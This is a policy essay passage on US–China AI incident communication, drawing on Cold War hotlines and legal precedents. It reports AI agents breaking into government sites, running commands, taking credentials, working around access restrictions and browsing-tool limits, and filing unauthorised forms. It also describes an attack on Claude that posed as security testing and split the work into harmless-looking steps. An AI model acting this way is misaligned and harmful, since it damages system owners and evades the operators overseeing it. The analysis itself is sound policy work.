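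All of this has happened during a thaw, and military contacts between China and the United States have broken down after earlier thaws. The MMCA was more than a year old when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China still suspended military contacts. It won't be clear whether the new arrangements are sturdier until one of the governments is angry.

### Sending a message without a conversation

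A hotline can carry a message in minutes, which may be all that a leader in Johnson's position in June 1967 needs. But it cannot make the other leader answer, believe the message or want the crisis to end. No memorandum will change this, because a leader who signs a promise to pick up the telephone can still be unavailable.

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow avoided part of this problem, more or less by accident, because it used teletypes, which print a message whether or not the recipient is willing to talk. Most of China's reasons for refusing a call are reasons not to speak. An officer can read a message without committing his government to anything, rewarding anyone or accepting a patrol as legitimate. Washington has mostly asked to speak to a named person in Beijing, and when that person declined, it had to send its explanation by letter, through an ambassador or on television.

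A written line would suit many AI incidents even better, because Chinese engineers could use technical details about an escaped American model even if nobody in Beijing was willing to speak to an American for a week. The sender could tell that the warning had helped without getting a reply, because the model's attacks would start to fail. But a written message could not show whether somebody in Washington had acted on purpose, which is what Jiang asked Clinton in 1999.

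## The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

The presidents agreed to an AI incident channel at their September summit in Washington, two years after a first attempt at AI talks had achieved very little. So far the channel exists only as one sentence in each government's account of the summit, and neither sentence specifies whether it will carry written messages or voice calls.

### From Geneva to Washington

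Washington and Beijing decided in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, and Chinese foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington wanted a specialised forum for managing AI's risks, while Beijing seemed to want something closer to the two countries' old climate talks, which partly served to steady the whole relationship.

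Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the Geneva talks modest. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed later in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva channel ended with the Biden administration. According to Asia Society, the State Department post that Center had filled ended then too.

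President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, would lead the talks for the United States. Security officials and diplomats had handled the subject for the United States in 2024, whereas Bessent is the official who negotiates tariffs.

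The talks took place the weekend before the summit, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

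Putting AI under the trade talks has a clear advantage because the trade negotiators actually meet and both presidents care about the results. But the officials who are supposed to be setting up an emergency line would now also have to handle any quarrel over tariffs or chips. Singer wanted export controls kept out of AI talks altogether, which is harder when trade negotiators run those talks.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Two days later, both governments published what they had agreed.

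### Two versions of one agreement

The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the list of results that China's foreign ministry published.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
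| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The two versions are so similar that officials probably negotiated one text, and each government then inserted its own word for the technology. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list of eight items does not include an agreement about vocabulary, and Xi still called it AI when he met Trump in November. Either Beijing never agreed to the change or it saw no reason to carry it out.

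The difference in names hardly matters for the dialogue, since diplomats can discuss a subject under two titles. It might matter for the channel, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" much more broadly than its ordinary meaning. If a bank's fraud-detection software wrongly froze accounts in both countries, a Chinese official could call that an AI incident, and an American who didn't want to discuss it could answer that the software was hardly super intelligence. A short list of agreed examples would prevent this argument while letting each side keep its own term.

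The two governments disagree more seriously about what the talks are for. After the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September a journalist asked Guo whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel, and that talking to Washington was part of building a relationship of "strategic stability" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

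An emergency line can work despite that disagreement, but Bessent's plans for the dialogue may be in tension with Kratsios's warning. In a 10 November speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Officials who compare tests for long enough tend to start discussing common standards, which Kratsios would probably regard as drift. China's published list did not include testing.

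### The November exchange

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Yonhap took the White House's wording to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Sources in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) said that officials were discussing AI cooperation in October as a possible result of that meeting. Bessent, who was due to travel to China for the meeting, said it would advance the dialogue. But two days before the presidents met, neither government had announced a date for a separate exchange.

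Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's account does not mention the dialogue or the channel, though it reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimum guardrails and had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a market-news site and a weak source for a president's exact words. Five days later, Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, still described the next exchange as set for November.

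Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or the presidents may count their own conversation as the exchange. If they do, its known result is that both men want guardrails, which neither defined. Ng reports that the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What nobody has decided

By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel, what each side would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes these gaps and cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. On the day the White House published its fact sheet, Berkowitz (2026) had raised the question of what would count as an incident in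 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

In the fullest description so far, Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. That is easy to apply to a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but much harder to apply to open-weight models. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model, alter it and use it to attack an American hospital, Beijing may know nothing about the attack.

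In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Staff at the centers are on duty around the clock and send each other short messages in agreed formats. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines the centers as a possible template for the AI channel.

A 1988 US–Soviet agreement on missile launches shows why the formats help. Before either side launches a long-range ballistic missile, it must give at least 24 hours' notice through the centres, stating the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. The officer on duty does not have to judge whether a launch is worth mentioning, and the officer receiving the notice knows what kind of message it is. Such notice might have prevented the American alarm over a Soviet training launch in March 1980.

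The centres are an incomplete model for the AI channel because most of their messages concern things a government plans to do, such as a launch or an inspection, and AI incidents are unplanned. They also depend on treaties to list what each side must report, and the United States and China have no AI treaty that could provide such a list. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required, although it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

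Al-Sayed's main objection is that the centres carry messages from governments about their own weapons, while the American government doesn't build the most capable AI models and mostly relies on companies to volunteer information about them. Some recent break-ins by AI models became public only because the companies reported them. She still sees a benefit in copying the formats, since governments must think about the technical and organisational questions behind a message before they can agree on what it contains.

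### One alert, from start to finish

Suppose an AI agent built by a San Francisco company escapes from a test in January 2027 and gets into the office network of a Chinese provincial power company. It copies passwords and maintenance manuals but does not touch the equipment that controls the grid. The example is invented, but an OpenAI agent has reportedly broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI says another of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June 2026.

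The company's engineers notice at 6 p.m., when it is 9 p.m. in Washington and 10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, and shut the agent down. The company largely controls whether anyone in Washington hears about it that night. Its lawyers want to know exactly what the agent did before they admit that it entered a foreign power company, so the engineers spend the night reading logs.

At 9 a.m. on Saturday, Washington time, the company decides to call the U.S. government. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said which office would take such a call. CAISI tests AI models, another agency protects American infrastructure from hackers, and the Treasury leads the talks with China. The company calls an official it knows, and the news takes five hours to reach someone with the authority to deal with it.

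Officials must now decide whether this is an incident. Before the summit, the Americans proposed alerts about threats to national security but did not say publicly whose security they meant. An intruder in a Chinese power company does not threaten the United States. Elmgren and Koh propose a stricter test that requires danger to life or property, and some stolen passwords would probably not meet that either. In Beijing the same facts would look like preparation for an attack on the grid, as Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American infrastructure did to many American officials. The officials argue for eight hours and decide to send a warning.

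Someone then has to write the warning, which, to be useful, would give the internet addresses the agent used, the times, the accounts it took over and the software flaw that let it in. Disclosing the flaw is difficult because American power companies may run the same software, and officials worry that Chinese hackers could exploit the flaw before those companies have fixed it. With no agreed format, officials can argue over whether to include each fact. The message goes out at 2 a.m. on Sunday and does not mention the flaw.

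It is mid-afternoon on Sunday in Beijing, and it is not clear who should receive the message. The commerce ministry has spoken for the AI talks, the foreign ministry announced them, and the Cyberspace Administration oversees AI models. An official in one of these bodies receives the message, has it translated, and looks for the right person at the power company, who gets it at 9 p.m.

The power company's own engineers found the intruder at six that morning, traced it to an American cloud provider and told the security services. The security services have treated it as an American operation for 15 hours, so the American message now looks like an excuse from a government that has been caught.

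The public agreement does not require Beijing to acknowledge the message or to refrain from retaliating while it checks. Chinese investigators would want evidence, such as the agent's full logs or an interview with the engineers. The company would probably refuse, because the logs could show a rival how its models work. Chinese officials would have little reason to be surprised, since Cai's conditions would protect Chinese developers from similar demands. The two governments have also not said who would declare the incident over, whether they would review it together, or whether either could publish its findings.

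Beijing might have preferred to ask about the intruder at six in the morning, before it grew more suspicious, but it is unclear whether it could have used the channel for that. Bessent described each government giving warnings about its own models. His description does not cover a government that finds an unidentified model in its network and wants to know whose it is.

A round-the-clock centre on the 1987 model would remove some but not all of these delays. The first column gives the hours from the story, and the second assumes permanent staff, an agreed list of incidents and a standard form.

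| Step | Hours with no arrangements | Hours with a standing centre |
|---|---|---|
| The company works out what happened and calls Washington | 12 | 12 |
| The call reaches officials who can deal with it | 5 | 0.5 |
| They decide whether to warn Beijing | 8 | 1 |
| They write and approve the message | 4 | 0.5 |
| The message reaches the Chinese power company | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 15 |

The Chinese engineers find the intruder after 20 hours, so the warning arrives 15 hours too late in the first case and 5 hours early in the second. The centre's work takes three hours, which leaves the company 17 hours to make its call. If the company waits a full day, the warning takes 27 hours and comes too late even if the centre works perfectly.

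Al-Sayed concludes that a channel like the nuclear centres is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. That seems too strong, because some companies report incidents voluntarily, and a centre would help whenever one did so quickly. But she is right that regulation matters, because the longest delay in the second column is inside the company, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing cannot shorten it unless American law requires faster reporting.

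### Substance or show

CBS News judged that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts it consulted thought the steps towards cooperation mattered because they created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Several critics doubt the AI part of the package, though not all for the same reason.

Some of the doubt concerns Trump's intentions. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance, he said that he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence and would not allow it. Supporters can fairly reply that an incident line doesn't regulate anyone, and that a president who wants no limits on AI can still want to know when a Chinese model has got into an American bank. This reply is weaker for warnings from the US to China, because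 an administration that won't require companies to report incidents will often not know of any to warn China about.

Abiri thinks the channel is a good first step but comes into use too late, since notifying the other side only helps once something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods goes some way towards this, but it would not require developers to run tests, and Abiri thinks American policy is an obstacle to such a requirement.

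A third worry is that Beijing values the dialogue mainly as a sign of good relations, and would drop it when relations soured. Guo's description of it as part of the wider relationship supports this reading. So does China's suspension of climate talks, which Geopolitechs compares with the Geneva meeting, and of military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. The United States has been no more reliable, because it let the Geneva channel lapse when the presidency changed hands. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi, as a compliment, that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but the dialogue may not survive a change of leader.

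The best way to protect the incident channel from political disputes is to separate it from the dialogue. The nuclear centres in Washington and Moscow kept working after the Soviet Union collapsed and after Russia invaded Ukraine, partly because their duty officers handle routine messages rather than summits. A Chinese government that wanted to show its anger could cancel a meeting about AI while a few engineers kept the channel running. It might not do so, given how it has treated military contacts. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, also warns that distrust could hold cooperation back.

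The lack of a published procedure is not yet strong evidence that the channel is merely symbolic. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union took between two and three months to get from an agreement in principle to a signed text for their hotline, and by early December 2026 Washington and Beijing had used about ten weeks. Their task is also harder, because they have to agree on what counts as an incident, whereas the 1963 negotiators could set up the hotline without defining a nuclear war. While their lawyers work on that definition, the two governments could name the offices at each end and exchange a test message, as the Moscow hotline's operators did every hour.

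## Can governments answer for private AI companies?

Washington and Beijing can tell each other over a hotline only what they themselves know. In the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments usually knew what their own forces had done, because those forces belonged to them. Boeing built the Minuteman missile, but the US Air Force owned it, and only the president could order a launch. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 strayed over Siberia. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy, who replied that he regretted the incident and would take precautions against another. Kennedy could promise this because he commanded the Air Force.

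Companies own most frontier models, so if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, the president might have to explain the actions of a firm he does not run. He might learn of the break-in after the victim did, and he could not be sure of keeping a promise to prevent another. Xi Jinping has more power over Chinese companies, but he might find it harder to persuade anyone that one of them had acted alone.

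### Five ways a company could start a crisis

A model may do something its developer never asked for, and in 2026 this happened to all three leading American companies. Besides the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) mentions three organisations that Anthropic's models entered without permission during tests, and several systems that Google's Gemini got into by guessing login details. Such cases are rare as a share of what the models do. OpenAI found some of its own by going back through "billions" of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But if, hypothetically, one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce about ten, in countries nobody had chosen.

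Customers can also misuse a model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into steps that looked harmless on their own. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. A victim who recognised that Claude had been used might have suspected an American operation, although Anthropic attributed the attack to China.

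If a thief steals a model's weights or the company publishes them, the company can no longer switch the model off. American companies hold the weights most worth stealing, while Chinese companies publish the most capable open ones. If a gang used a stolen American model against Chinese hospitals, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that the model had been stolen. If the gang used Moonshot's Kimi K3 against American hospitals, Washington could blame Moonshot for publishing it, but Moonshot could not withdraw the copies already downloaded. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta said this broke its terms of use, but it could do little else.

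Refusing access to a model can also cause trouble. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems. A government left off such a list may feel that a foreign company has decided whose power grid is safe. Australian officials were not worried, and iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes their advice that government bodies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected. Chinese officials might worry more, because the companies that refuse to serve Chinese customers come from the same country as the hackers those officials fear most.

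One precedent comes from the war in Ukraine. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink internet service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He later said he had not wanted SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right, but during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a president would have made a decision like that.

Finally, a company may learn of an attack before its government does, and can announce it when it likes. Anthropic says it coordinated with the authorities over GTG-1002, but it published the accusation itself on 13 November 2025, two weeks after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea, which survived. A Cold War government that caught the other side spying could keep quiet until a summit was over. A company has no duty to consider the summit, and its customers would reasonably object if it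 hid an attack on them for diplomatic reasons. Governments will have to get used to this, because such reports are becoming longer. In the malware catalogue Malpedia, the entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) carries one group's label, while the entry for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 carries 37.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

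The best-documented case of a company's model causing trouble for a foreign government comes from Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of it. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics.

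Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, runs the site. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or a password. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and it wrote files to the server. OpenAI says the agent was still looking for the figure it had been given to find.

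The data were totals, not patients' records, and have since become public. OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian sites. On one, the Victorian health department's reporting system, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics.

The Australian public did not hear about any of this for more than three months. Most of the dates below come from documents that the government tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age summarised.

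| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the break-in | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia had an email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

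OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox where the public can report security problems. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said staff looked at the inbox once a day and that many of its messages were hoaxes. They saw OpenAI's email the following afternoon, spent the next few days checking it, and confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September.

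The email also said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the company said that the model had retrieved some, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the choice of inbox to a parliamentary committee in October. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* quotes him as saying that his colleagues had thought of the incident "as a technical situation" and wanted to reach "the technical counterparties". The explanation is believable, because an outside researcher who finds a hole in a government website is supposed to write to an inbox like that one. But OpenAI's staff used that procedure to report a break-in by their own model.

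On 23 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who was in New York for the UN General Assembly, spoke by telephone to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then told reporters that he had expressed "Australia's extreme concern", and complained that the company had taken far too long to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. He ordered a rapid review to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies had noticed nothing. Five days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised help for the agencies affected and money for Australian cyber defences.

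In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes two of the most important recommendations, which are to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Albanese also plans legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can impose fines. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach, and it is still unclear whether the agent's actions broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

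### If the portal had been Chinese

This was a dispute between a company and the government of an American ally, and Albanese took his complaint to a chief executive. Australia and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, and Australian ministers treated the break-in as an accident. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called its impact relatively minor.

Chinese investigators would have started by suspecting espionage, because an intruder who runs commands, takes credentials and leaves files on a server looks like someone who plans to come back. China's security ministry already accuses the US National Security Agency (NSA) of such break-ins, most prominently in October 2025, when it said the NSA had hacked the centre that keeps China's standard time. Investigators would also quickly find that Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after he retired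 as the NSA's director. None of this would be proof, but an official in Beijing would be taking a risk by leaving it out of his report.

During the Cold War, the Soviet government took a private company's mistake for American espionage. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines jumbo jet, killing all 269 people aboard. The airline was from South Korea, an American ally, and the plane had strayed into Soviet airspace because its crew made a navigational error. Soviet leaders insisted that it had been on an American spying mission. Their divers recovered the flight recorders, which could have helped to settle the matter, but Moscow kept them secret for nine years.

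The delay would also do more damage in a case involving China. Chinese agencies might have found the agent, though Australia's did not. If China's agencies had found it in June, they would have waited 83 days for the first message from the American side. That message would have contained a false statement about credentials, which would have looked like a lie to Beijing. The public row would have begun on 23 September, the day before Xi met Trump at the White House.

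Beijing would also have less leverage over OpenAI than Australia has. Australia can make accepting its rules and fines a condition of doing business there, but OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Beijing would therefore have to press the US government, and the dispute would be between states from the start.

China's state news agency covered the Australian breach calmly. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) kept to what Albanese and Marles had said, including that the harm was minor, and did not blame Washington. That is mildly reassuring, although it is easier to stay calm about a breach in another country.

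### When a state has to answer in law

International law does not usually hold a state responsible for what its private citizens and companies do. The standard statement of the rules is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a company's act counts as the state's own if the state has given the company governmental powers, if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later acknowledges and adopts the act.

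"Control" has a strict meaning here. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and had helped to choose their targets. It still did not hold Washington responsible for the rebels' crimes against civilians, because the United States lacked "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them. By that standard the Medicare breach was clearly not an act of the US government, which buys OpenAI's products but did not direct the model to look for skin medicines.

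A government can more easily become responsible by accident through adoption, which means accepting a private act as its own. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice treated the seizure as private, but held that the occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and the government had kept the hostages there. Suppose an American developer's AI agent escaped and copied manuals from a Chinese power company, and American intelligence then asked the developer for the files. The United States would be close to adopting the break-in.

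Under the duty of due diligence, a state can also be at fault for failing to stop something it did not do itself. The leading case dates from the first years of the Cold War. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

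This duty requires a government to do what it reasonably can once it knows, or should know, of the danger. A government can meet it even if it fails to prevent the harm. In an AI incident, it would probably have to make the company stop, warn the victim and help to clean up. A prompt message through the new incident channel would be good evidence that the government had met its duty.

Governments disagree about whether the duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of experts with American and Chinese members agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it saw too little state practice to call due diligence a binding rule in this field. China has come closer to accepting a binding rule in its published position.

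Because the duty depends on what a government knows, it also gives governments a reason not to ask companies about incidents. A rule that makes companies report them leaves Washington better informed, but also more answerable to Beijing, because American officials will find it harder to say they did not know. I doubt ignorance will protect a government for long, though, since after the break-ins of 2026 any government with a frontier developer on its territory should expect more break-ins.

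Albania's case also shows that a judgment may have little effect between hostile blocs. The court awarded Britain about £844,000, but Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

Washington and Moscow once accepted a stricter rule for space. The Soviet Union wanted to ban private companies from space, but the United States, where AT&T had just launched the Telstar satellite, refused. Under the compromise in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each state must authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space and is as responsible for them as for its own. If a SpaceX rocket fell on Shanghai, the United States would owe China compensation regardless of fault.

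A similar rule for AI would give each government a strong motive to watch its companies, and would give victims a government to complain to. But the superpowers accepted the space rule when private companies launched almost nothing, so it added little to what they had to answer for. Neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to sign an AI rule soon, because it would make Beijing answer for every gang that downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, and Washington for each of OpenAI's billions of runs.

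### How much control do Washington and Beijing have?

The US government has had loose control over American AI companies, though the White House tried to tighten it in October 2026. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had filed 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

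The next day Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the behaviour into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic had informed each agency and the White House. It judged the practical effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

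The White House reacted the same day. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, broke the news that AI companies would now have to report and fix such incidents. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the directive as the task force's first "action". Washington now demands the reports that an incident channel would need, but still depends largely on companies being willing to send them.

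State law fills only part of the gap. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. But the law mostly defines such incidents as events that kill or injure people or show a greater risk of catastrophe, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

Washington can punish a company. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on some military uses of Claude, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic kept its limits and went to court. A Chinese company seems very unlikely to do the same.

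Beijing's powers are broader. The Cyberspace Administration reviews AI models before companies offer them to the public. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A state-backed fund holds 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and has a seat on its board. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start.

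Chinese companies also have to report faster. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to tell the authorities about a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. But these rules are mainly about attacks on the operator's own network, and it is unclear whether they would cover a Chinese AI agent that broke into someone else's network in another country.

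Even so, Beijing sometimes learns late what Chinese companies know. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The company did not promptly tell the Chinese industry ministry, which responded by suspending a partnership with it for six months. Other Chinese companies have probably concluded that they should tell Beijing first, in which case a victim abroad would have to wait to be told.

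Because of these differences, American officials in a crisis could truthfully deny having ordered an intrusion but could promise little about preventing the next one. Chinese officials could promise more, but few people in Washington would believe their denials. American politicians have argued for years that Chinese companies must do what the Communist Party asks, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, largely for that reason.

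Officials also tend to assume that the other country works like their own. A Chinese official who has spent a career in a system where companies do not defy the state may find it hard to believe that an American company hacked a foreign ministry by accident and then told nobody for a month. He can also point to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures, which showed that the NSA was collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other American companies under secret orders.

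### Can companies calm a crisis?

Defenders of the companies can reply that the companies also make crises less likely, and the Australian case partly supports this. The Australian government learned of the break-in only because OpenAI searched its old records and reported what it found, including the flaw the agent had used. By contrast, the Soviet government hid a pair of flight recorders for nine years. Most of the Australian anger was about how slowly and carelessly OpenAI had told the government, which the company could easily improve. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately.

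Company engineers can also answer questions that diplomats cannot. The technical briefing on 22 September did more to establish what had happened than the previous twelve days of official checking. Kelly and his American colleagues spoke to company representatives in Shanghai and Beijing in April, so some of the people who would have to talk in a crisis with China have already met. On the day Albanese made the breach public, Altman and other chief executives addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, about the risks of AI.

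A company can also turn off or restrict its model, an advantage over the Cold War, when nobody could recall a missile after launch. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them, and OpenAI has since restricted its models' access to the live internet during training. Companies lack this control over open-weight or stolen models, and they can only stop what they have noticed, which took OpenAI up to 54 days.

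Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* describes an earlier case of unintended AI behaviour that OpenAI discussed in public only after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI conceded that it needed to be more open and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The G7 countries' existing voluntary scheme collects a different kind of information. In the company report quoted in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer describes general precautions such as testing and monitoring, which would not help a foreign government learn about a specific intrusion.

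The Australian review suggested protecting companies that report incidents and near misses, so that they risk less by being honest. The protection would be modelled on an Australian rule that limits how the government can use information from victims of cyberattacks. The review also suggested criminal penalties for companies that fail to prevent harm. The two measures can work together if the protection is clear and the offence is narrow. Otherwise, a company that discovers a break-in will consult its lawyers before it tells anyone else.

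An American or Chinese company that directly warned a victim in the other country could also get into trouble at home. American export rules can restrict what a company tells Chinese government bodies about software flaws, and a Chinese company that warned an American agency before telling Beijing would risk the treatment Alibaba received. OpenAI handled its message to Services Australia badly, but it was free to send it. Washington and Beijing could each give their companies standing permission to warn a victim in the other country immediately, as long as the companies sent their own government a copy.

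## Does AI leave leaders time to manage a crisis?

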